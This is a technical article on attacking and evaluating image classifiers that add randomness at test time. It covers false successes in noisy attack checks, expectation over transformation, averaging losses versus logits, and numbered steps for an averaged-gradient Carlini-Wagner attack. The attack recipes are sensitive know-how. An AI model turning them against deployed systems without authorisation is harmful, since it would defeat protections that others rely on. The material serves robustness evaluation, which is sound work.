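Randomness affects the gradient first. In a real network, the gradient from one draw is the average gradient plus a random part. If the random part is three times as large as the average in every coordinate, Adam's running average of squared gradients is ten times what it would be without noise. Progress towards the boundary then slows to about a third (1/√10) of its noise-free rate, and the random part pushes the image sideways, which adds distortion without bringing the image closer to the boundary.

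In the two-input model, the gradient of the gap is always (3, 4), so noise affects only whether the hinge is active. The margin loss pushes towards the boundary with strength 5c when the noisy gap is positive and zero when it is negative. The average push is therefore 5c(1 − p), which balances the pull back towards the original input when 2s = 5c(1 − p).

| Trade-off constant c | Distance at balance | Error rate p there |
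|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 4% |
| 0.08 | 0.143 | 28% |
| 0.16 | 0.200 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.315 | 87% |
| 2.9 | 0.364 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.413 | 98% |

Without noise, every c above 0.08 led to the same point at distance 0.2. With noise, a larger c leads to a larger distance and a higher error rate, so choosing c effectively sets the target. A binary search could still find the right c if its success check were reliable.

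But the plain attack checks for success with the same single draw, and accepts any draw that gives a wrong label. At the original input, 2.3% of draws give a wrong label, so if the attack makes 1,000 checks there, it records about 23 successes at zero distortion. These successes are false because the classifier made an ordinary random error on an input the attack had not yet changed.

These false successes then push the search over c toward smaller values. With Foolbox's default settings, the search starts at c = 0.001, for which the input settles only about 0.0024 from its starting point. In 10,000 steps, the attack records about 240 false successes, so it treats c = 0.001 as large enough and tries half that value. The smaller value also appears to work, and so does every later one. By the ninth value, c is about 0.000004, and the search has never tried a value near the 0.16 needed for a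 50% error rate. The attack returns the closest "success" it recorded, at a distance of almost zero.

When an image is farther from the boundary, false successes don't occur at the start of the search, but they begin well before it reaches the boundary. If the boundary were 1.0 away from the image in this model, the error rate at a distance of 0.69 from the image would be about one in 1,000, so 10,000 checks there would record about ten false successes. Longer runs record more of them because rare errors have more chances to occur.

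The evaluator's conclusion from such a run depends on how they score it. If they accept the successes the attack recorded, the minimum distortion is close to zero and the classifier looks extremely fragile. If they pass the returned images through the classifier again, it labels them correctly under fresh noise about 98% of the time in this example, and so looks almost perfectly robust. Neither result shows how the classifier responds to a competent attack.

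Even if the attack found the nearest boundary point perfectly, fresh noise would undo half of its successes, because the error rate at that point, at distance 0.2, is 50%. With κ = 0, the attack is designed to return such points.

On real networks, noise can undo far more than half of the attacks. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked ordinary networks with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reduced accuracy to 0%, and then applied noise or compression to the adversarial images. At the best strength, this restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. A flat boundary would not allow so much recovery, so the region of the wrong class around these images is probably narrow and curved. This fits their curvature measurements, in which the largest second derivatives were on average about ten times as large at adversarial images as at the originals.

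They also tracked how the network classifies one adversarial image as the noise gets stronger. The network first outputs the adversarial class, then the correct class, and finally an unrelated class. The range of noise levels that restores the correct label, which they call the recovery window, shrinks as the adversarial image moves farther from the original, and eventually disappears. The attacker in this experiment didn't know about the noise, so the high recovery rates are weak evidence that noise would work against an attacker who plans for it.

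### Repairing the success check

One fix is to raise the confidence κ so that the attack continues past the boundary. An attacker with white-box access can turn off the noise, run the attack on the underlying network and set κ high enough for the adversarial example to withstand the noise. In the two-input model, a 95% error rate requires the wrong class to lead by 1.645 standard deviations of the noisy gap, so κ = 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the attack stops at (1 + 0.82)/5 = 0.364. In a real network, the standard deviation depends on the image and the scale of the logits and isn't known in advance, so the attacker has to try several values of κ and measure the error rate for each.

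If the attacker leaves the noise on, κ makes false successes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With κ = 0.82, a draw at the original input has about a 0.013% chance of passing the check. That is about 0.13 expected false successes in 1,000 checks, but about 12 in the 90,000 steps that Foolbox's defaults allow.

The other repair is to check each candidate with several draws. Athalye and colleagues required the classifier to be wrong 10 times out of 10. At the original input in the two-input model, the chance of this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. But at distance 0.2 it is still about one in 1,000, so an attack that takes 10,000 steps there will record about ten successes. Even with a strict check, keeping the closest image that ever passed favours lucky draws.

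For this reason, the evaluator should measure the final image's error rate on new draws not used in the search. With 1,000 new draws, an error rate near 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Ten errors in ten new draws are much weaker evidence, but the evaluator can still be 95% confident that the error rate is above 74%.

The test for a successful attack also has to match how the classifier makes its predictions. For a classifier that votes over repeated passes, Dziedzic and Krishnan counted an attack as successful if the most frequent label was wrong. On CIFAR-10, an attack that accounted for a single injection of noise left accuracy at about 40% or higher, while one that accounted for many passes and ran for many iterations reduced it to 0%.

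### Why a failed attack is not evidence of robustness

The errors above come from the attack's measurements of the classifier, and they would occur even if the noise removed no adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call this cause of gradient masking "stochastic gradients".

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) isolates the effect by adding Gaussian noise only to a network's output probabilities. This noise cannot move the network's decision boundary, yet the plain Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded less often at larger noise levels. The attack recovered when it averaged over 10 to 100 draws and ran for twice as many iterations. The drop in the plain attack's success rate was therefore due to masking.

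The best-known case from the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients is a defence by Xie and colleagues that resizes each ImageNet image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions, with about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested an attack that ignored the randomization, one that assumed a single fixed combination, and one that used a small fixed set of combinations. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

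Athalye and colleagues instead drew new patterns at every step and optimized the average over them. Accuracy fell to 0.0% at an l∞ budget of 0.031, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class for every image, even under the 10-out-of-10 rule. They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. Its adversarial examples worked for those patterns but failed on others, and these failures had made the defense look robust.

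In another defence in the study, stochastic activation pruning, the network randomly drops some of its internal values on each pass. Its developers had tested it with only one gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 10 draws per step and fixed a numerical problem, accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget. Under the 10-out-of-10 rule, accuracy was slightly higher but still below 10%, so the same attack gave different results depending on the rule for success.

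A common test for gradient masking compares attacks with and without gradient access, but it is unreliable for randomized classifiers because noise disrupts both kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind on which attacks without gradient access failed. Many of these attacks estimate a slope by comparing the loss at two nearby points. If the points are 0.0002 apart and each measurement contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 7, which is larger than either slope in the two-input model.

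The Boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels, can fail even earlier. It must start from a misclassified image, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found that only about 20% of its initial images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began. A randomized classifier can therefore withstand both kinds of attack and still have adversarial examples close to its inputs.

### The evaluation rules that followed

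The main rule is to attack the classifier's average over its randomness instead of one draw at a time. Carlini and colleagues included this rule in their 2019 checklist, and *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) applied it by averaging the loss or the logits of networks that add noise in both training and use. Tramèr and colleagues later gave the more general reason that an attack's loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. The loss from one draw is not consistent, because a lucky draw can give an unaltered image a good value.

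Under the 2019 checklist, evaluators should also state what the attacker knows about the randomness and confirm that the attack succeeds when the randomness is fixed to one value. The classifier is then deterministic, so the plain attack should work. If it fails, something other than the randomness is blocking it.

Lucas and colleagues ran this kind of test on DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model before classification. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive version of PGD. It kept 67% when every pass used the same noise, 83% when two noise patterns alternated, and the full 88% with three. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. Some of the rise from 67% to 88% may be real robustness, because an adversarial example must work for several noise patterns, and some may reflect a weaker attack.

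Computation time is not a valid reason to skip the stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one. Later evaluations have used very large amounts of computation on this principle. *ADBM* (2024) ran 200 PGD steps with 20 draws per step against a version of DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, which requires 400,000 evaluations of the denoising network for a single image.

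But averaging during the attack does not make the final score reliable. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that scoring this kind of defence with one pass per image could be highly unstable, even when the attack had averaged over 20 draws per step. It therefore separates the attack from the scoring and reports results for both a single pass and 50 passes. As in the voting example above, using more passes led to more consistent results, whether an image was usually classified correctly or usually misclassified. When the paper rescored adversarial examples from an earlier attack, robust accuracy was substantially higher than originally reported, as would be expected if the original count included false successes.

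## Averaging gradients over random perturbations

When a classifier adds noise to its input, the gradient from one draw can point almost anywhere, but the mean over many draws approaches the gradient of the average loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used such a mean to attack their own defence, a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel at test time. Their estimate of the gradient is

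(1/n₀) · Σᵢ ∇L(x + rᵢ, y)

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and n₀ is the number of draws. Each rᵢ is an independent sample from N(0, σ²I), which means Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The attacker makes n₀ noisy copies of the current image, computes the gradient of the loss at each copy, and takes the mean. Li and colleagues used this mean in PGD for l∞ attacks and in the Carlini-Wagner attack for l2 attacks.

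### Why the mean of the gradients is the right gradient

The attacker wants to change the average loss over the noise, J(x) = E[L(x + r, y)]. If x moves by a small step h, the loss at each noisy copy changes by about h · ∇L(x + r, y), so the average loss changes by the average of these amounts. The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients:

∇E[L(x + r, y)] = E[∇L(x + r, y)]

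This requires that the noise distribution doesn't depend on x, which is true of Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. The estimate is also unbiased, so its expected value is the true gradient for any n₀, even n₀ = 1. More draws only reduce the estimate's variance.

The loss must also be continuous. The corner in the hinge is harmless, but the predicted label jumps at the decision boundary, so the average of its gradients does not equal the gradient of its average. In the two-input model with noise of σ = 0.1, the error rate at the boundary rises by about 4 per unit of distance, while the mean gradient of the labels is zero for any number of draws. The attack therefore averages the gradient of a loss and uses labels only to check for success.

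There is a way to estimate the slope from labels alone. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tested an estimator based on Stein's lemma, which multiplies each output by the noise that produced it:

∇E[F(x + r)ᵧ] = E[ (r/σ²) · F(x + r)ᵧ ]

This method needs no gradient of the network and works even if F outputs only a label. Salman and colleagues found it quite weak in practice and suspected its variance was too high. A calculation supports their suspicion. If the two-input model had 3,072 inputs and the gap still depended on only one direction, the noise in a one-draw estimate of the error rate's slope at the boundary would be about 98 times as long as the slope itself. Averaging nearly 10,000 draws would make their lengths equal.

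### From dropout to noise-trained models

The Carlini-Wagner attack first averaged over randomness in 2017, against a defence that used dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, usually only during training. The defence kept it on after training, ran each image through the network repeatedly, and rejected the image as adversarial if the outputs varied too much. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that this defence caught 75% of adversarial examples from the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

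Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "rejected" as an additional class, with a logit that grew with the variation. The defence still detected 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. They attributed this to a difference in scale, since the variation came from probabilities and the rest of the loss came from logits, so no single value of c suited both.

Their second attempt abandoned the additional class. They drew K copies of the network, each with its own fixed pattern of dropout, and replaced the margin loss with

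f′(x′) = Σⱼ f_Zⱼ(x′)

where f_Zⱼ is the ordinary margin loss on copy j. If every copy gives the target class and K is large enough, a new dropout pattern will very probably give it too, and the outputs will hardly vary. This attack fooled the defence 98% of the time. The paper calls the loss an average although the formula is a sum, but the difference only rescales c. It doesn't give K.

The mean l2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1. Some of that increase comes from the success criterion, which required the attack to fool the classifier under nearly every dropout pattern. As in the two-input model, a stricter criterion lengthens the perturbation even when the classifier stays the same. Even so, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* named dropout as the only one of the ten defences it tested that was not completely broken.

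Expectation over transformation (EOT) generalized the idea. Athalye and three co-authors introduced it in 2017 for classifiers that receive randomly transformed inputs. In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues wrote the attack's objective as E[f(t(x))], where t is a random transformation, and followed the mean gradient over new samples of t at each step. Tramèr and colleagues later pointed out that the same method works for any randomness in a model, including inside the network. Li and colleagues' estimator is EOT with t(x) = x + r.

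Li and colleagues averaged gradients over random perturbations in the 2019 version of their paper to rule out gradient masking as the source of their classifier's robustness. They had a second reason in the l2 case, because they had found in other work that year that averaging also strengthens attacks on adversarially trained networks, which have no noise to average out. Both reasons lead to the same formula, so they could use one attack on both their randomized classifier and the deterministic one they compared it with. The paper doesn't give the number of perturbations averaged (n₀) or state whether each step used new draws, and both choices affect the strength of the attack.

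### Losses, logits or probabilities

EOT averages over the randomness but does not specify whether to average the logits, the probabilities or the loss. The network converts logits to probabilities, and the attack computes its loss from one or the other. Because these steps are nonlinear, averaging at different stages gives different results.

Suppose three random draws give a two-class classifier logit gaps of 1, 1 and −3, where a positive gap means a correct label. A majority vote is correct. The average of the three hinge losses is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, so an attack on the average loss continues. The average gap is −0.33, so the hinge loss of the averaged logits is zero and an attack on that loss stops. The probabilities of the correct class are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.503, so a classifier that averages probabilities is still barely correct.

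Each average therefore suits a different definition of success:

| Quantity averaged | Margin loss with κ = 0 | Zero when | Suitable success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | mean of max(gapᵢ, 0) | every draw is wrong | a high error rate on single passes |
| Logits | max(gap of the mean logits, 0) | the mean logits favour a wrong class | a classifier that averages logits |
| Probabilities | max(log of the ratio of mean probabilities, 0) | the mean probabilities favour a wrong class | a classifier that adds probabilities, and roughly a majority vote |

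The ratio in the last row is the mean probability of the correct class divided by that of the leading wrong class. With a single draw, the logarithm of this ratio equals the logit gap, so all three losses are the ordinary margin loss.

When an untargeted attack averages losses, the leading wrong class can differ between draws. Some draws may push the image towards dog and others towards ship, and the wrong votes may then be too divided to beat the correct class. Averaging logits or probabilities instead gives a single leading wrong class at each step. A targeted attack avoids the problem whether it averages losses, logits or probabilities.

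#### The logarithm of the mean probability

Salman and colleagues worked out the case of averaged probabilities for randomized smoothing and its majority vote. Their attack, SmoothAdv, raises

−log( (1/m) · Σᵢ F(x′ + rᵢ)ᵧ )

within a fixed l2 budget, where m is the number of draws. They warn against confusing this with the average cross-entropy loss, which takes the logarithm of each probability first. Raising the average loss amounts to looking for an adversarial example of the underlying network that withstands noise. Raising the loss of the average lowers the smoothed probability of the correct class, which is closer to what the vote depends on. An earlier paper on randomized smoothing had tried the average loss and found the attack ineffective.

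The gradients of the two objectives explain much of this. The gradient of SmoothAdv's objective averages the single-draw cross-entropy gradients, weighting each draw in proportion to its probability of the correct class. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one draw and 0.01 on another, the second draw contributes about ten times as much as the first to the gradient of the average loss, even though it is already misclassified and the attack has nothing left to gain from it. In SmoothAdv's gradient, the first draw, which is still classified correctly, contributes about nine times as much as the second.

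This objection applies much less to the Carlini-Wagner attack. With κ = 0, a draw that is already misclassified adds nothing to the average margin loss, so only the draws still classified correctly contribute to its gradient. The experiments on randomized smoothing used cross-entropy, so they are not evidence that averaged margin losses fail.

Averaged probabilities still don't match a vote exactly, because a vote counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. Salman and colleagues show that multiplying the logits by a constant β before the softmax shrinks this difference as β grows, because each probability approaches 0 or 1 and their mean approaches the share of votes. But a larger β makes the objective harder to optimize, because the gradient approaches zero on most draws. Salman and colleagues left open whether increasing β would improve the attack.

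An attack can succeed even when its loss doesn't match the classifier's decision rule. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a set of three networks that decides by majority vote, using a loss based on the mean of the three probability vectors. They knew that this loss was inconsistent with the vote, since fooling two networks is enough. The attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at an l∞ budget of 0.031. An unsuitable average is a reason to distrust a failed attack, but it doesn't invalidate a successful one.

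### The noisy two-input model

At the boundary of the noisy two-input model, half of the draws have a positive gap. The gradient of the hinge loss on one draw therefore has a length of either 5 or 0, and the mean gradient over many draws has a length of 2.5.

The average hinge loss still has a nonzero gradient at the boundary, so the attack continues past it. The attack settles at the same distances as the plain attack because averaging losses doesn't change the expected gradient. With enough draws, the hinge of the averaged logits instead depends only on the mean gap and is zero beyond s = 0.2, as if the classifier had no noise. The table assumes exact averages.

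| c | Averaged losses: distance | Error rate | Averaged logits: distance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.104 | 17% | 0.125 | 23% |
| 0.16 | 0.200 | 50% | 0.200 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.315 | 87% | 0.200 | 50% |
| 2.9 | 0.364 | 95% | 0.200 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.413 | 98% | 0.200 | 50% |

With averaged losses, c determines the error rate, as it did for the plain attack. If the success check were reliable and the target were a 95% error rate, Foolbox's search over nine values of c would narrow to c = 3.25, where the input settles at 0.369 with an error rate of 95.5%.

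With averaged logits, the error rate stays at or below 50% for every value of c. To exceed 50%, an attacker has to raise the confidence κ. The earlier value of κ = 0.82 gives an error rate of 95% for any c above about 0.15.

Averaged logits also need enough draws to be reliable. With c = 1 and new draws at each step, the balance is at 0.315 for one draw, 0.241 for ten and 0.214 for a hundred, compared with 0.200 for an exact average. The hinge of a noisy average is biased because it cuts off the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, a bias that averaged losses don't have. Salman and colleagues note a similar bias in their own estimator, which takes the logarithm of a noisy average. Both biases shrink as the number of draws grows.

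### The averaged-gradient attack step by step

The version below averages losses and attacks a classifier with Gaussian noise at test time.

1. Decide what counts as fooling the classifier, for example a 95% error rate on single passes. Choose n₀ and σ, and set the bounds and starting value for c as in the plain attack.
2. Set w so that x′ equals the original image x, and reset Adam's running averages.
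3. Compute x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and draw new noise r₁, …, rₙ₀ from N(0, σ²I).
4. Run the network on x′ + r₁, …, x′ + rₙ₀, compute the margin loss for each copy, and take the mean f̄.
5. If the network mislabels nearly all of these copies, and x′ is closer to x than any stored image, test x′ on 100 separate draws. Store it if it reaches the target.
6. Compute the gradient of ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f̄ with respect to w and take one Adam step. Go back to step 3 until the iterations run out.
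7. Lower c if the attack stored an image for this value, and raise it otherwise. Go back to step 2 until the search has tried its full number of values.
8. Round the stored images to 256 levels. Starting with the closest, measure the error rate on 1,000 new draws, and return the first image that reaches the target, with its distance and error rate.

The mean in step 4 covers only the margin loss. If the attack also computed the distance term at the noisy copies, the noise would add a random vector to the gradient. With σ = 0.1, n₀ = 10 and a CIFAR-10 image, this vector would have a length of about 3.5. The distance term's true gradient, 2δ, has a length of only 1 when the perturbation has a length of 0.5.

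The noisy copies can have pixel values below 0 or above 1. The attack should clip them only if the defence does. If the classifier already adds its own noise, the attack should not add more. Adding the same amount again makes the total standard deviation √2 times too large, so the attack optimizes against a noisier classifier than the real one.

#### Choosing σ

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the defence's σ and gave the attack the same value, 0.7 on MNIST and 100/255 (about 0.39) on CIFAR-10. This is the natural choice against a classifier that adds noise at test time, because the attack then averages over the same noise distribution as the classifier.

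If the attacker of the two-input model used σ = 0.05 instead of 0.1, they would predict a 95% error rate at distance 0.282, where the true rate is only 79%. With σ = 0.2, the attack would continue to 0.529, 45% further than necessary. Checking success on the real classifier would reveal both errors, and the search over c could correct them here because the model is linear. In a real network, the wrong σ can also change the direction of the mean gradient, which no value of c corrects. A classifier without noise at test time has no σ to copy, so the attacker has to find a useful value by experiment.

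#### New draws or fixed ones

Drawing the noise once and reusing it makes the objective deterministic. Adam, the binary search and any early-stopping rule then work as they do on an ordinary network. Salman and colleagues reused the same draws at every step when they generated adversarial examples for training, because they expected this to stabilize the attack.

The drawback is that the attack only has to fool the draws it was optimized on. In the two-input model, with n₀ fixed draws and a large c, the averaged loss stops moving the input once all n₀ draws are misclassified. A new draw is then misclassified with an average probability of n₀/(n₀ + 1), which is 50% for one draw and 91% for ten. Overfitting can be much worse on images, which have thousands of directions in which an attack can exploit the peculiarities of particular draws. This is how the ImageNet defence with random resizing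 and padding withstood its developers' attack on a small fixed set of patterns. The dropout attack of 2017 also used fixed draws and succeeded 98% of the time, so a large enough fixed set can be adequate, but only a test on new draws can establish whether it is.

Drawing new noise at every step avoids most of this overfitting. It also means the screening in step 5 needs no extra passes, because the attack computes x′ before drawing the noise, so the n₀ passes give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. With fixed draws, x′ depends on the noise, so the attack needs separate passes even for a first screening.

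#### Averaging within each step

The attack has to average gradients over the random perturbations at each step. Tramèr and colleagues show this with Mixup Inference, a defence that blends the input with randomly chosen other images and averages the logits over 15 blends. Its developers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished adversarial examples, which left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at each step, with new images each time. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. Averaging the results of several failed attacks doesn't produce a successful one, because each attack has already followed poor gradients to a poor end point.

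The Carlini-Wagner attack already does some averaging, since Adam steps along a running average of past gradients. In the earlier example, in which noise slowed Adam to about a third of its noise-free rate, ten draws per step raise this to 73% and a hundred to 96%. Ten steps with one draw each take as much computation as one step with ten draws and cover more than four times the distance. They also drift further sideways, however, and reducing the step size enough to prevent this removes the advantage. For averaged losses, many small single-draw steps can therefore substitute for averaging within the step, although a graphics processor can compute ten draws in parallel but must take ten steps in sequence. This substitute doesn't work for averaged logits or probabilities, because the attack needs all the draws before it can apply the hinge or the logarithm.

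### How many draws, and what they cost

The random error of a mean of n₀ independent gradients falls as 1/√n₀. At the boundary of the two-input model, the push from one draw has a mean and standard deviation of 2.5. The last column is based on Foolbox's default maximum of 9 values of c and 10,000 iterations for each.

| n₀ | Standard error of the push | Relative to the mean | Gradients per image |
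|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 100% | 90,000 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 32% | 900,000 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 10% | 9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 3% | 90 million |

The number of gradients computed per image is the number of values of c times the number of iterations times n₀, and the success checks add further passes. If a graphics processor computes 10,000 gradients per second, ten draws take 90 seconds per image, or 25 hours for 1,000 images. With a hundred draws, the same 1,000 images take more than ten days. An evaluator can save time by attacking fewer images, or by using few draws at first and more for the last values of c. Reducing the number of iterations is riskier, as it is for the plain attack.

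The number of draws needed also depends on the target error rate. For averaged losses in the two-input model, the relative error of one draw is √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the error rate at the current point. This relative error is only 15% at the original input, where nearly every draw gives the full gradient, but over 400% at distance 0.364, where p is 95%. With ten draws there, about 60% of the steps have no push towards the wrong class, because all ten draws are misclassified. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 1,900 draws there, compared with 100 at the boundary. A strict success criterion therefore requires more draws per step as well as a longer perturbation.

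Published attacks have used widely different numbers of draws per step. Athalye and colleagues used ten against stochastic activation pruning and added the gradients instead of averaging them. This makes no difference to an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, but it would multiply c by ten in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Salman and colleagues tested how the number of noise draws affects the attack by running 20 steps of PGD against smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with between 1 and 128 draws per step. With one draw, their attack did worse than ordinary PGD on the underlying network without noise. It improved steadily with more draws, with no noticeable gain beyond 128. At 128 draws, the attack uses 2,560 gradients per image and budget, far fewer than a Carlini-Wagner search with ten draws. The limit of 128 applies to their classifiers, their loss and a majority vote, so it is a reasonable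 starting point for other attacks but not a general rule.

At the upper end, Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations per step for 100 steps, or 2 million gradients per image. The network was deterministic, but its output changed abruptly with tiny changes to the input. They drew the perturbations in pairs, r and −r, which can reduce the error without requiring more gradients. At the boundary of the two-input model, exactly one member of each pair has a positive gap, so a single pair gives the mean push of 2.5 with no error. Away from the boundary the pairs help less, and in a strongly curved network they may hardly help.

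The final score takes far more draws than the gradient, but it is computed only once per image and needs no backward passes. Salman and colleagues scored each attacked image with 100,000 noisy copies. Their classifier abstains when the vote is too close to pass a statistical test, and they counted abstentions as errors. With fewer copies, the classifier abstained more often, which lowered its measured accuracy under attack even though the adversarial examples were no better. The number of passes per vote is part of the classifier's definition, and an evaluation should report it separately from n₀.

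### Wrapping the model

The simplest way to run an averaged attack with an existing library is to wrap the randomized model in a function that makes n₀ passes and returns the mean output. The attack needs no changes, because the library treats the wrapper as an ordinary classifier and the wrapper's gradient is the gradient of the average.

The wrapper also determines what the attack averages. If it returns mean logits, the Carlini-Wagner attack computes the hinge of the averaged logits. With κ = 0, the attack then stops where the noisy two-input model has an error rate of about 50%, however large c is. Averaging losses requires changing the attack's loss function, because the wrapper merges the draws before the loss is computed.

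If the wrapper returns mean probabilities and the attack treats them as logits, the loss becomes a difference between probabilities. Such losses often failed in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison. Returning the logarithm of the mean probabilities avoids this and gives the margin loss for averaged probabilities in the table above.

The library's success check also goes through the wrapper, so it tests the mean of n₀ passes, which gives far fewer false successes than a single pass. At the original input of the two-input model, the mean gap over ten draws is more than six standard deviations above zero, so false successes almost never occur there. They are more common nearer the boundary. At distance 0.12, where the true error rate on single passes is 21%, the mean of ten draws is negative about 0.6% of the time, so 1,000 checks would record about six successes. An evaluator who uses a wrapper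 must therefore still test the returned images on the unwrapped classifier with new noise.

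## Why averaging can help against a model with no randomness

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network from 92.8% to zero, even though a deterministic network gives its exact gradient in one backward pass, without averaging. The attack took PGD steps along the averaged gradient, and the paper called it second-order because it was derived from the second derivatives of the loss. The same four researchers later used the averaged gradient in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The derivation of the second-order attack has a gap, however, and a peculiarity of MNIST networks probably explains the drop in accuracy better.

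### From a flat loss to a random shift

The argument starts from a known failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks, which Tramèr and five co-authors described in 2017. Training should find weights θ for which even the worst point in the ball has a low loss. It may instead find weights for which only the attack's own point, x_adv, has a low loss:

L(θ, x_adv, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

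They called this a degenerate global minimum. The training attack fails on such a network, but a better attack succeeds. One of their remedies was to train with a multi-step attack such as PGD. Li and colleagues claimed that PGD training suffers from the same problem, and they reasoned as follows:

1. The solution of the min-max problem is a saddle point, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is zero. In practice, training flattens the loss around each image, which leaves gradient-based attacks with little to follow.
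2. Where the gradient is zero, curvature decides how a small perturbation r changes the loss: L(x + r) − L(x) ≈ ½ rᵀHr. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.
3. Among perturbations of a fixed length, the best one points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which the loss curves most.
4. Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pixels. Power iteration is cheaper. It starts with a random direction d and repeatedly replaces it with Hd divided by its length, which turns d towards the dominant eigenvector.
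5. The attack can estimate Hd without computing H, as the change in the gradient over a short shift: (∇L(x + ξd) − ∇L(x))/ξ. Since ∇L(x) is zero, one power-iteration step gives simply the direction of ∇L(x + ξd).

A gradient at a randomly shifted point therefore replaces a second-order direction and takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient. The last two steps come from a 2017 training method by Miyato and colleagues. Li and colleagues averaged the gradient over many Gaussian shifts to reduce its variance, divided the mean by its length, and used the result as the PGD step.

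### The MNIST results

The table gives accuracy on MNIST at an l2 budget of 4.0. Ensemble training adds adversarial examples computed on other networks.

| Training method | Training examples | PGD | Second-order attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | l∞ | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | l∞ | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| Ensemble | l∞ | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | l2 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | l2 | 91.7% | 81.7% |
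| Mądry and colleagues | l2 and l∞ in turn | 73.2% | 18.3% |

A budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST, since it lets an attacker turn 16 black pixels completely white. Li and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the attack at 2.0, enough for four such pixels. Accuracy was then 41.04%, apparently for the TRADES network, although they don't name the network beside that number.

The collapse of the two l∞-trained networks shows that their l2 robustness was much lower than the PGD results had indicated. The size of the gap may be partly due to how PGD was set up. In the printed formulas, PGD adds the raw gradient, while the second-order attack divides its gradient by its length. If the code followed the formulas, small gradients alone would have slowed PGD down.

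The 96.6% for the l2-trained network is hard to believe. A similar MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained against l2 attacks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* kept only 71.8% accuracy at half the budget. Both of Li and colleagues' attacks probably missed many adversarial examples for their l2-trained network.

Under l∞, the second-order attack hardly beat PGD on the l∞-trained networks. At a budget of 0.3, it lowered accuracy from PGD's 92.5% to 91.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 95.6% to 94.7% for TRADES. This counts against the argument from flatness, which doesn't depend on the norm. If a flat loss had severely weakened PGD, the second-order attack should have had a large advantage under l∞ too.

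Li and colleagues took the ensemble result as support for their hypothesis because ensemble training is supposed to prevent degenerate minima, and the second-order attack did no better than PGD on that network. But two gradient-based attacks can also agree because both fail on the same images, and the experiment included no gradient-free attack to rule this out.

#### Nothing similar on CIFAR-10

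Li and colleagues state that they saw no similar results on CIFAR-10. The 2018 version of their paper on the noise defence had reported a drop from 69% to 63% at an l2 budget of 0.39 for the l∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Even this drop may reflect a weak PGD baseline, because interpolating between Rony and colleagues' results for the plain Carlini-Wagner attack on such a network gives about 64% at the same budget.

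One-step adversarial training can reach a degenerate minimum on CIFAR-10. This makes the 2019 explanation, that the images have too many dimensions for adversarial training to reach even such a minimum, doubtful as a general rule. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure, now called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises and can exceed clean accuracy.

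The loss is not flat in these networks either. Teymourian and colleagues describe it as nearly linear while the network is still robust, and strongly curved once overfitting begins. They track this with the cosine similarity between the gradients at the starting point and at the attacked point, which falls when the gradient changes direction between them. In one CIFAR-10 run, the similarity began to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under the one-step attack. A degenerate minimum can therefore exist without the flat loss that Li and colleagues regarded as its cause.

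### The curvature term averages to zero
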